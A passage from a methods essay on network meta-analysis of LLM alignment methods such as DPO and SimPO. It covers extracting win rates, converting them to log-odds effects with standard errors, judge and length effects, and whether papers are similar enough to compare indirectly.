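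In alignment papers, the win rate is easy to extract because it is in a labelled cell, but other details are harder. The judge's version may be in an appendix, the preference data in a footnote, and the origin of a baseline in a caption that is partly wrong. Tidying names automatically adds a risk. Ritzert's pipeline merges "GCN", "GCN\*" and "GCN (tuned)" into one method, which suits a leaderboard, but in an alignment paper the asterisk might mark a copied score. Also, 63.9% is low for a sparse network, where one missing row can remove the only link to a method.

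One reasonable approach is to have a model find the tables and copy the numbers, while two people independently classify each score by node, origin and judge, then settle their disagreements. At Park and colleagues' rate of eight minutes per table, 100 papers with two tables each would take one person about 27 hours. The extra fields would add time, but the job would still be feasible by hand.

### A sample extraction sheet

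The four columns below each show a record from a paper already described. All four records are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, with the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and opponent.

| Field | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 | Record 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by | Meng and colleagues | Li and Xu | Li and Xu | Li and Xu |
| Node | DPO | DPO | SimPO | UIDPO |
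| Preference labels | PairRM | ArmoRM | ArmoRM | ArmoRM |
| Tuning | Authors tuned every method | See original paper | Published SimPO settings | Best of a dozen settings |
| Length-controlled win rate | 40.3% | 48.2% | 51.9% | 49.0% |
| Raw win rate | 37.9% | 47.5% | 47.4% | 44.8% |
| Who ran it | Meng and colleagues | Copied from Meng and colleagues | Li and Xu | Li and Xu |
| Decision | Keep | Enter once, under the original paper | Keep | Keep |

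Even in this small case, the answer depends on where a score came from. Comparing UIDPO's 49.0% with DPO's 48.2% directly from the table of copied rows puts UIDPO ahead by 0.03 on the log-odds scale. The sheet leads instead to a comparison through SimPO. UIDPO is 0.12 behind SimPO in Li and Xu's own runs, and SimPO is 0.22 ahead of DPO in Meng and colleagues' runs with the ArmoRM labels, so UIDPO comes out 0.10 ahead of DPO. The two answers differ by 0.07, which is the gap between the two teams' runs of SimPO. Li and Xu's error of 2.5 points is about 0.10 on this scale, so neither figure is good evidence that UIDPO beats DPO.

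## Turning reported scores into effects with standard errors

The extraction sheet holds percentages, but a network meta-analysis requires an effect and a standard error (SE) for every comparison, with all the effects on one scale. Papers on preference methods usually report neither, so the analyst must calculate both from the reported win rates. The choices made in that calculation can determine which method ranks highest.

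### Effect scales

Most papers compare two methods against the same opponent, and the effect is then the log odds ratio introduced earlier. A rise from 50% to 55% is an effect of 0.20 on this scale, while a rise from 5% to 10% is an effect of 0.75. The starting rate therefore matters for win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, where some SFT models start below 10% and others above 25%.

Some papers have the judge compare two methods head to head. The log odds of that win rate are the effect, so no subtraction is needed. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, introduced HyPO, a version of DPO that ignores the reference model on pairs where that model favors the worse answer. They trained HyPO and DPO from the same Llama-3 checkpoint with the same settings, and HyPO won 55.9% of the direct comparisons, an effect of $\ln(0.559/0.441) =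 0.24$. Their main results use an enhanced HyPO, with a stronger reference model and an extra margin. This version scores 34.7% against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 24.3% for DPO, an effect of 0.50. The two versions belong in separate nodes of the network, even though both are called HyPO.

For accuracy on tasks with right answers, the analyst can use either the log odds ratio or the difference in percentage points. Percentage points are easier to explain, and they work well if every paper uses the same test and the models start from similar accuracy. Otherwise they can predict impossible results, such as a five-point gain for a model that already scores 97%. Ratings from 1 to 10, as on MT-Bench, need a separate network of differences in mean rating.

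A log odds ratio computed from overall win rates can understate a method's improvement on each prompt when the odds of winning vary between prompts. Suppose a baseline's log odds of winning are −2 on half the prompts and +2 on the other half, and a new method adds exactly 1 on every prompt. The baseline wins 50% overall and the new method wins 61%, so the log odds ratio computed from these overall win rates is 0.45 instead of 1. A benchmark with more uniform prompts would show a larger effect for the same improvement. This is one reason to keep AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard in separate analyses, even though both yield log odds ratios.

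### Length-controlled and raw win rates

*RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simplification of SimPO that stops learning from a preference pair once the model separates the two answers by a set margin. It reports DPO and SimPO as baselines. When both are trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO has a length-controlled win rate of 40.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and SimPO has 43.8%. The log odds are −0.40 and −0.25, so SimPO leads by 0.15. The raw win rates of the same two models are 38.1% and 38.0%, which gives an effect of about zero.

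The choice of metric also changes the effect in the paper's other three settings:

| Setting | DPO, length-controlled | SimPO, length-controlled | Effect | DPO, raw | SimPO, raw | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.2 | 43.8 | 0.15 | 38.1 | 38.0 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, ArmoRM labels | 48.2 | 55.6 | 0.30 | 47.5 | 49.6 | 0.08 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 20.3 | 30.2 | 0.53 | 17.9 | 32.1 | 0.77 |
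| Gemma-2-Instruct | 70.4 | 72.4 | 0.10 | 66.9 | 65.0 | −0.08 |

On Gemma 2 the sign flips. (The second row needs tracing before anyone uses it. Its DPO scores match those of Meng and colleagues to the last decimal, although Wu and colleagues say they tuned every baseline.)

The two metrics differ because judges tend to favor longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected for this with a logistic regression. For model $m$, opponent $b$ and prompt $x$, the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer is

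$$\sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\big(\Delta_{\text{len}}/s\big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ measures general quality, $\Delta_{\text{len}}$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is its standard deviation, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how much length influences the judge, and each $\psi$ measures how a model's performance varies with difficulty. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over the 805 prompts. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the opponent's.

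In a test of the length correction, GPT-4 Turbo was told to be concise or detailed. Its raw win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. However, if a training method makes a model long-winded, its users have to read the long answers, and the length-controlled win rate only estimates how the model would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

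The length-controlled win rate seems the better primary outcome for comparing training methods, partly because it looks steadier across teams. When training starts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO's length-controlled lead over DPO is 0.18 in Meng and colleagues' results, 0.15 in Wu and colleagues' and 0.21 in Yuan and colleagues'. The raw leads are 0.11, 0.00 and 0.07. Three teams are too few to establish that the length-controlled win rate is steadier, so a second analysis should use the raw win rates. A single network should never combine length-controlled win rates from some papers with raw win rates from others.

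### Ties, judges and opponents

Papers treat ties differently. Suppose that on 100 prompts, against the same baseline, method A has 30 wins, 20 ties and 50 losses, while method B has 40 wins, 10 ties and 50 losses. The log odds ratio for B over A is 0.29 if the analyst drops the ties, 0.20 if each tie counts as half a win and 0.44 if ties count as losses. When papers report all three counts, the analyst can apply the same rule to each of them. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026) excludes ties and reports only the resulting percentages, so its win rates do not match AlpacaEval's standard ones.

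Changing the judge can alter an effect without changing the ranking. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same five systems, each against GPT-4 Turbo. All three judges ranked the systems in the same order, which the paper calls surprisingly stable. But the gap between Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large is 0.33 on the log-odds scale with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 0.66 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.08 with Mistral Large. Self-preference may account for part of this, since two of the judges were rating their own answers. Methods trained from one checkpoint probably differ less in style than these systems do, but Li and Xu's reversal between two judges suggests that the choice of judge still matters.

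A change of opponent is easier to handle in principle. If the Bradley–Terry model applies to whole models as well as to single answers, the log odds that one model beats another equal the difference between their strengths, and the strength of a shared opponent cancels as a shared baseline does. An analyst can then combine effects measured against GPT-4 Turbo, effects measured against an older GPT-4, and head-to-head results. Dubois and colleagues use the same property to predict the win rate between any two models on their leaderboard, but their formula has this property by construction, whether or not judges behave that way. The property could fail if good formatting helped a method beat a weak opponent but gave it no advantage against a strong opponent that formats just as well. Even if the Bradley–Terry model is right on each prompt, it holds only approximately for overall win rates,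 because averaging over prompts shrinks log odds as described above.

Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, compared their method, MMPO, with DPO and SimPO on AlpacaEval 2's prompts, but their setup was far from the usual one. Each model's opponent was its own SFT checkpoint, and the scores are averages over two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. MMPO's win rate peaks at 68.1% on a model with 135 million parameters and at 63.4% on one with 8 billion. The higher score does not mean the smaller model is better, because the two models faced different opponents, and Najafi and Fyshe warn against comparing win rates across sizes.

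Najafi and Fyshe started their 8-billion-parameter model from the Llama-3-Base SFT checkpoint that Meng and colleagues released, which allows a rough test of the Bradley–Terry assumption. DPO's best win rate against that checkpoint is 64.5%, an effect over SFT of 0.60. The same effect calculated from Meng and colleagues' win rates against GPT-4 Turbo is 1.21. The gap may be due to the different opponents, the judges, the additional preference data, or the lighter form of fine-tuning that Najafi and Fyshe used for this model. Choosing the best epoch by the benchmark itself would, if anything, have raised their figure and narrowed the gap. It seems safest to restrict the main analysis to one judge and one opponent, and to add papers like this one in a second analysis, with the Bradley–Terry assumption stated.

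### The standard error of an effect

If the judge gave a plain yes or no on each of $n$ independent prompts, the SE of a win rate would be $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Converting to log odds divides this by $p(1-p)$:

$$\text{SE}\left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

If a paper reports an SE for a win rate, dividing that SE by $p(1-p)$ gives the SE on the log-odds scale. If it reports a 95% interval, the width divided by 3.92 gives the SE. When two methods are compared through a common opponent, their variances add. With 805 prompts, the length-controlled RePO effect of 0.15 has an SE of 0.10 and an interval from −0.05 to 0.35. The raw effect also has an SE of 0.10, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.20. A head-to-head result involves only one win rate, so HyPO's effect of 0.24 over DPO has an SE of 0.07.

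AlpacaEval's judge gives a probability that the model's answer is better, and these graded scores vary less than zeros and ones with the same average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that the yes-or-no formula overstates the SE of such scores. Li and Xu's results agree with this. For SimPO's raw win rate of 47.4% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, they report an SE of 1.54 points, while the formula gives 1.76. With Llama-3.3-70B as judge, the reported and formula SEs are both 1.75, which suggests that this judge's preferences were close to all-or-nothing. Multiplying by the GPT-4 Turbo ratio (1.54/1.76) lowers the RePO SE from 0.10 to 0.09. This is an approximation, because a length-controlled win rate also contains error from the fitted regression.

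Shared prompts lower the SE further. Both methods answer the same 805 prompts, so a prompt that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other, and part of the luck of the draw cancels. With $\rho$ for the correlation between the two methods' scores across prompts, Miller gives

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

Papers almost never report $\rho$, although an analyst can compute it where a team has released its judgments for each prompt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, offers a substitute. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, the paired SE of a difference is usually about the same as the SE of one model's score, which corresponds to a $\rho$ of 0.5. With that value, the RePO SE would fall to 0.06 and the interval would run from 0.03 to 0.27, which just excludes zero. However, all of Wang's data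 come from tests with right answers, and Wang leaves open whether the rule holds for other evaluations.

These formulas rely on a normal approximation, and *Position* (2025) argues against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points. AlpacaEval 2 is large enough, but MT-Bench, with 80 questions, isn't. Grouped questions cause a different problem, because several questions about one passage carry less information than the same number of unrelated questions. On DROP, a reading test, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the SE.

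### Decoding, training seeds and judges

The usual standard error estimates how much a score would vary across new sets of prompts. The score could also change with the model's random choices during decoding, the random seed used in training, or the judge.

Decoding noise can be large. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) attribute between 11% and 34% of the variance in their scores to repeated sampling from the same model with the same prompt. Wang found that decoding usually contributes more to the error of a paired difference than the choice of questions does. But when a model gives one answer per prompt, the spread of scores across prompts already contains this noise, so the usual SE covers it. Teams can reduce the noise by sampling several answers to each prompt. Wang estimates that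 on HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, pairing alone makes differences of about 8 points detectable, and pairing with repeated sampling lowers this to 2 to 4 points.

Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute, because it changes the model's behavior as well as reducing the noise. For AlpacaEval 2, Meng and colleagues used temperatures of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in different settings. They chose the value for Llama-3-Base by trying several with DPO, then used it for every method. The temperature is therefore the same for every arm within a setting, though it may suit DPO slightly better than the other methods.

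Variation between training seeds is harder to account for because a different seed produces a different model, which may do better or worse on many prompts at once. Adding prompts therefore does not average the difference away. If each method was trained only once, this variation can't be estimated, and the paper's SE leaves it out.

Judge noise doesn't shrink with more prompts either. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analyzed a safety benchmark with three judges and found that the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance. In the paper's safety and ideology applications, SEs calculated without accounting for such choices were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Applying that correction to an effect would overstate its uncertainty, because a judge that gives every method low scores lowers both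 arms and much of the error cancels, though a bias toward one method's style does not. If every paper in the network uses the same judge, the analyst can leave this error out and describe the result as performance according to that judge. If the judges differ, the error becomes part of the variation between studies.

### Imputing a seed variance

When a paper reports only one training run per method, the analyst can estimate seed variance from studies with several runs. The analyst converts each reported standard deviation across runs to log odds by dividing it by $p(1-p)$, then averages the squares to get a variance, $\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2$, to add to every trained arm. If a paper reports an average over $R$ training runs, the added variance is $\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2/R$.

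Feng and Pilanci trained DPO and ORPO three times on each combination of three models and three datasets. The standard deviations of the length-controlled win rates range from 0.10 to 1.67 points for DPO and from 0.50 to 2.82 points for ORPO. On the log-odds scale, the pooled standard deviation is 0.05 for DPO, 0.12 for ORPO and 0.09 for the two together.

Pooling is necessary because three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation: the 95% interval for the true value stretches from about half the estimate to six times it. Some of the reported values also look too small. A standard deviation of 0.10 points is less than one prompt in 805, which is hard to believe for independently trained models. However, the spread between runs probably includes some decoding noise, which the analyst would then count twice, making the standard error too large. Li and Xu's error of about 0.10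 in log odds covers both training and evaluation. A range from 0.05 to 0.10 per arm therefore seems reasonable, and the analyst should try both ends.

For the RePO effect of 0.15, the SE changes as follows:

| Sources of error and adjustments | SE | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 805 independent yes-or-no trials per arm | 0.10 | −0.05 to 0.35 |
| With graded preferences | 0.09 | −0.03 to 0.32 |
| With shared prompts too, at a correlation of 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.03 to 0.27 |
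| With a seed standard deviation of 0.05 per arm | 0.09 | −0.04 to 0.33 |
| With a seed standard deviation of 0.10 per arm | 0.15 | −0.16 to 0.45 |

The crude SE of 0.10 ignores the correlation between the arms, which makes it too large, and the variance between training seeds, which makes it too small. If seeds matter little, these errors roughly cancel and the SE is about right. An analyst who corrects only for the shared prompts would conclude that SimPO beats DPO on this checkpoint, but including the seed variance makes the difference too uncertain to support that conclusion. More training runs might reduce the uncertainty enough to support it, but more prompts would not.

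### Effects that share a baseline

A multi-arm paper yields several effects measured against the same baseline, and their errors are related. If the SFT model happened to do badly on the day, every method looks better against it. For effects of B and C over a baseline A, the covariance is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat d_{AB}, \hat d_{AC}) = \operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_A) - \operatorname{Cov}(\hat\theta_A,\hat\theta_B) - \operatorname{Cov}(\hat\theta_A,\hat\theta_C) + \operatorname{Cov}(\hat\theta_B,\hat\theta_C)$$

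If the arms' errors are independent, the covariance between the two effects equals the variance of the baseline. If shared prompts make the errors correlated, and all arms have the same variance and every pair of arms has the same correlation, the two effects have a correlation of exactly one half, however strong the correlation between arms is.

In Wu and colleagues' Llama-3-Instruct results, the SFT model has a length-controlled win rate of 24.0%. DPO's effect over it is 0.76 and SimPO's is 0.90. Treating the arms as independent yes-or-no trials, the variances and covariance of these two effects are

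$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 0.0120 & 0.0068 \\ 0.0068 & 0.0119 \end{pmatrix}$$

The variance of SimPO's effect over DPO is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which gives the SE of 0.10 found above. Without the covariance, the SE would be 0.15. Omitting it would also make the SFT model's score look more certain than it is, since the analysis would treat one set of 805 answers as two independent sets. The paper reports ten methods including SFT, so it supplies nine effects and 36 covariances.

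Only arms that the team trained have seed variance. The SFT node here is the starting checkpoint, so it has none. A seed standard deviation of 0.05 adds 0.0025 to each of the two diagonal entries and does not change the covariance. If DPO were the baseline, its seed variance would also enter the covariance, because a DPO run that scored high by chance would lower every other method's effect.

Some papers report effects with SEs but no SE for the baseline. If the SEs of all three comparisons among A, B and C are available, the covariance follows from them:

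$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat d_{AB}, \hat d_{AC}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{SE}_{AB}^2 + \text{SE}_{AC}^2 - \text{SE}_{BC}^2\right)$$

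## Judging whether the papers are similar enough

An indirect comparison works only if effects carry over between papers that use different checkpoints, data and judges. Standard errors can't establish this, because they measure only how far an effect might move if the same team ran its experiment again. Before fitting any model, the analyst therefore has to judge whether the papers are similar enough to compare indirectly, relying more on the extraction sheet and knowledge of how the methods behave than on the win rates.

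### What transitivity requires

Transitivity requires studies of different comparisons to be similar, on average, in the features that change effects. *Low awareness of the transitivity assumption in complex networks of interventions* (Spineli, Kalyvas and colleagues, 2024) lists five interchangeable ways to state this requirement, and most of them are easy to adapt to alignment papers.

One version of the similarity assumption is that papers comparing B with A and papers comparing C with A have similar distributions of effect modifiers, which are features of a study that change the difference between two methods. Papers making the same comparison may differ from each other. *Is network meta-analysis as valid as standard pairwise meta-analysis?* (Jansen and Naci, 2013) shows that if the mix of studies is the same for both comparisons, a modifier makes the effects vary but doesn't bias the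 indirect estimate.

Another version of transitivity requires the shared baseline to be the same in every study. In the example of dietary advice, Chaimani and colleagues warn that transitivity may fail if patients see the dietitian weekly in one set of trials and monthly in the other. The label "SFT" also means different things in different papers. Meng and colleagues use it for the model from which DPO starts. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Xiaoyi Li started every method from a released chat model, so SFT there is an alternative to DPO, trained on worked solutions. Linking the two papers through "SFT" would therefore treat two different nodes as one. The model that matches Meng and colleagues' SFT is Li's starting model, before any further training.

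Transitivity also requires that a single experiment could include all the methods, which is the eligibility rule from the chemotherapy example. A related version of this requirement is that a paper's reasons for leaving out methods should have nothing to do with how well those methods would have done. Li ran no reinforcement learning on the larger models because each run needed two GPUs, which is a harmless reason. Dropping a baseline because it beat the new method would violate the requirement.

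### How imbalance becomes bias

Let $x$ be an effect modifier, such as model size, and suppose that the effects of B and C over A both change by $b$ for each unit of $x$:

$$d_{AB}(x) = \alpha_B + b\,x, \qquad d_{AC}(x) = \alpha_C + b\,x$$

The true effect of C over B is then $\alpha_C - \alpha_B$ at every value of $x$. If the papers on B have an average of $\bar x_{AB}$ and the papers on C an average of $\bar x_{AC}$, the indirect estimate is

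$$(\alpha_C + b\,\bar x_{AC}) - (\alpha_B + b\,\bar x_{AB}) = (\alpha_C - \alpha_B) + b\,(\bar x_{AC} - \bar x_{AB})$$

The last term is the bias, which is zero if the feature doesn't modify the effects ($b = 0$) or if the feature's average is the same in both sets of papers.

Meng and colleagues' results provide realistic numbers. On the log-odds scale, DPO's effect over SFT is 1.21 from Llama-3-Base and averages 0.63 from the other three checkpoints. The corresponding figures for SimPO are 1.45 and 0.92. With $x = 1$ for Llama-3-Base and 0 otherwise, $b$ is 0.58 for DPO and 0.53 for SimPO, or about 0.55 for both. If 80% of the papers on DPO used Llama-3-Base but only 20% of the papers on SimPO did, the bias in SimPO's effect over DPO would be $0.55 \times (0.2 - 0.8) = -0.33$. SimPO's lead over DPO averages 0.28 when the two are compared directly, so the indirect comparison would put DPO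 slightly ahead.

Ades and colleagues call the use of one $b$ for both methods the shared effect modifier assumption, and find it reasonable within a class of similar drugs. If the slopes differ, the true effect of C over B depends on $x$, and the error for a target value $x^*$ is

$$b_C\,(\bar x_{AC} - x^*) - b_B\,(\bar x_{AB} - x^*)$$

If $b_B$ and $b_C$ differ, it is not enough for the two sides to have the same average $\bar x$. The error is then $(b_C - b_B)(\bar x - x^*)$, so the estimate is right for the average paper but wrong for a team whose model is much larger.

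### Rankings that reverse with model size

Li tested whether the order of alignment methods depends on model size. The experiments used one codebase, about 240 training runs and four sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model family, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The training problems came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. SFT learned from reference solutions, and the preference methods learned from pairs built out of the model's own attempts. Li also tried three forms of reinforcement learning, the best of which was SGRPO. The score is accuracy on 1,319 test problems, so no judge is involved. These are the main results, in percent:

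| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | not run | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run |

Among the trained models shown, SimPO ranks last at the three smaller sizes and first at 7B. SFT leads SimPO by almost 16 points at 1.5B and trails it by more than nine at 7B.

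The choice of test matters as much as model size. At 1.5B, the scores of SFT, DPO, KTO, SimPO and SGRPO span 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. The narrowing of the gaps is a solid result, but the order on MATH could easily be chance, because each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Li describes that order as another reversal, with SimPO rising from fifth to second. On three tests of general reasoning, the trained models' averages differ by at most 0.47 points.

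In the experiment with 20 DPO variants, none beat plain DPO significantly after correction for multiple tests, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. Li's conclusion that practitioners can safely use plain DPO goes further than the data allow, because the experiment could have missed real differences of several points. ORPO scored 4.1 points above DPO, and even that difference was not significant after correction.

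The study also covers only one model family. Li trained all the weights in models up to 3B, but at 7B used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The two techniques gave almost the same results at 3B, so LoRA probably doesn't explain the reversal, though Li lacked the hardware to check at 7B. A software bug also fed the training data in the same order whatever the random seed, so each 7B score effectively comes from a single run. After fixing the bug, Li retrained the 1.5B models with three seeds each, and SimPO's score fell from 43.4% to 38.7%. The 3B scores come from one or two seeds.

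Answer formatting also affects the scores. The 3B starting model gets 62.9% under lenient scoring, which accepts any answer format, and 10.7% under strict scoring, which requires the expected one, so the 3B column measures formatting more than arithmetic. At 7B, DPO ranks first under lenient scoring with 85.0%, compared with 81.0% for SimPO and 80.3% for SFT, so SimPO's rise to first place depends on strict scoring. Under either rule, SFT falls from best at 1.5B to worst at 7B among SFT and the four preference methods.

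### A chain that fails at both sizes

These results show what happens to an indirect comparison when model size differs between papers. Suppose that one paper had compared SimPO with DPO only at 7B, another had compared DPO with SFT only at 1.5B, and nobody had compared SimPO with SFT. The measured effects, in percentage points of GSM8K accuracy, are:

| Effect | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO over DPO | −10.41 | 1.97 |
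| DPO over SFT | −5.28 | 7.43 |
| SimPO over SFT | −15.69 | 9.40 |

Within each column, the first two effects add up to the third. The chain instead takes one effect from each column:

$$1.97 + (-5.28) = -3.31$$

A team with a 7B model would conclude that SimPO is slightly worse than SFT, when it is 9.4 points better. A team with a 1.5B model would expect SimPO to score three points lower than SFT, when it scores almost 16 points lower. Swapping the sizes gives −2.98, which is no better.

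The chain's estimate still doesn't match the measured effects after a change of scale or a switch to lenient scoring. In log odds, the chain gives −0.06, while the measured effects are 0.62 at 7B and −0.64 at 1.5B. With lenient scoring, using the original 1.5B runs, for which Li reports both kinds of score, it gives −9.78 points, while the measured effects are 0.68 at 7B and −12.51 at 1.5B.

The two imagined papers contain no sign of the error. Both could report excellent experiments with small standard errors, and neither compares SimPO with SFT, so no direct result would contradict the indirect estimate. An analyst could catch the error only by noticing the model sizes on the extraction sheet and knowing that size affects the results.

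### Features that change the effects

Jansen and Naci recommend using prior knowledge to list the likely effect modifiers before comparing results across studies, because choosing them to explain differences already observed can lead to false conclusions. For alignment methods, that knowledge comes mainly from experiments that vary one feature and hold the rest fixed. Li's results support including model size in the list, and other experiments support including several other features.

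**Model family.** Janiak and colleagues found that DPO and KTO swapped places on safety between LLaMA and Qwen2. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) also found that the difference between DPO and KTO depended on the model family. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on safe answers written by a stronger model, then tested them on prompts about violence. Supervised fine-tuning alone brought OLMo to a safety score of 95.6%. Adding DPO lowered it to 63.1%, whereas KTO and ORPO kept it above 95%. On Llama, all three methods stayed above 95%, so the gap of more than 30 points between DPO and KTO appeared only on OLMo.

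The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model family. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B improved substantially when the training rewarded incorrect answers, while Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B did not. The paper attributes the improvement to the training bringing out benchmark answers that the model had already memorized. So when a study reports that a Qwen model improved over its starting point, the method may account for little of the gain.

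**Starting checkpoint.** Even checkpoints from the same training run can respond differently to the same further training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, and one from 5 billion tokens later. Both learned from the same recorded answers with the same random rewards, but the later checkpoint's accuracy rose more. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), reinforcement learning with misleading rewards helped the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B far more than its Instruct version. The paper suggests that the base model's initial score was too low because the model did not fit the testing format. If so, part of its gain only corrected that score.

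Random rewards are a probe rather than a serious alignment method, so these two experiments are little help in comparing DPO with SimPO. Feng and Pilanci provide more relevant evidence. They find that DPO usually needs to start from an SFT model, while ORPO seems to depend on one less. Papers will therefore tend to favor ORPO over DPO if they start from base models, but not if they start from SFT models.

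**Whether the preference data came from the model itself.** Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO, once on a fixed set of answers and once on answers that the model had just written. The same reward model labelled both sets. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
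| Starting checkpoint | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| DPO on fixed answers | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| DPO on the model's own answers | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from training on its own answers as on fixed ones, while Zephyr gained less than half as much. The effect can also change during training. After one round on fixed answers, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from a second round on its own answers but only 3.0 from another round on fixed ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model benefits first from diverse answers and later from good ones. If that's right, reviewers have to judge the data source and the checkpoint together, because neither predicts the effect alone.

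These gains are for DPO over its starting checkpoint. If the source of the data changed SimPO's gains by the same amount, SimPO's effect relative to DPO would stay the same even though each method's effect relative to the checkpoint varied. An analyst should therefore list modifiers separately for each comparison.

**Distance between training and test prompts.** Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarize Reddit posts and tested it on Reddit posts and news articles. The judge compared each summary with one written by a person. Summaries from the DPO model won 89.9% of the time on Reddit posts and 58.1% on news. Those from the GRPO model, trained with a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer relative to others sampled for the same prompt, won 62.6% on Reddit posts and 58.8% on news. DPO therefore led by 27 points on Reddit posts but trailed by less than one point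 on news. The distance between the two kinds of text seems to matter, since models trained on engineering questions did about as well on cooking questions.

Switching judges clearly changes scores, but the evidence that it changes the estimated differences between methods is weaker. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models mark answers to difficult questions, with the correct answer supplied. Leniency, which they define as the share of a judge's errors in which it passes a wrong answer, varied by up to 56.1 points between models and fell by 28.9 points with more detailed instructions. But the judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, so these large shifts involve few verdicts, and leniency toward every method largely cancels out when methods are compared.

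A judge that favors one method's style is a bigger problem. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tests marketing ideas, reports that changing the judge often reorders models and that some judges consistently prefer particular ones. Those models are finished products, so Karouzos and colleagues offer a closer test. They rescored the answers to cooking questions with a judge told to penalize engineering-style reasoning. For models whose SFT data covered both fields, DPO's effect over SFT changed from −1.9 points to 0.7, though differences this small could be noise. Together with Li and Xu's reversal between two judges, this seems enough to keep the judge on the list, below size and checkpoint.

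### Pool, restrict or stop

The next step is to list these features for each comparison, as the table does for three comparisons that a reader might want to connect.

| Possible modifier | SimPO over DPO, Meng and colleagues | UIDPO over SimPO, Li and Xu | PPO over DPO, Janiak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 7B and 8B | 8B | 7B |
| Family | Mistral, Llama 3 | Llama 3 | Original LLaMA |
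| Starting checkpoint | Two SFT models, two released chat models | Released chat model | SFT model |
| Preference data | Existing pairs or own answers, depending on checkpoint | Pairs labelled by ArmoRM | Instruction and safety data |
| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | LLaMA-3.1-70B |
| Opponent | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Reference answers |

A difference between columns matters only if the feature plausibly changes the effects being compared. The gap between 7B and 8B, for example, probably doesn't matter. If no important difference remains, the analyst can pool all the results. On this basis, the analyst could pool Wu and colleagues' comparison of SimPO with DPO, which starts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with Meng and colleagues' results from the same checkpoint.

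If the columns differ but overlap, the analyst can restrict the network to the overlap. For example, the earlier chain from UIDPO to DPO used only Meng and colleagues' results for Llama-3-Instruct with the ArmoRM labels, so the two columns match on every row. The answer then applies only to that setting.

These papers are too different to support a comparison of PPO with SimPO through DPO. The two columns differ in model family, data, judge and opponent, and no subset of the results removes those differences. An estimate would be easy to calculate, but there would be little reason to believe it.

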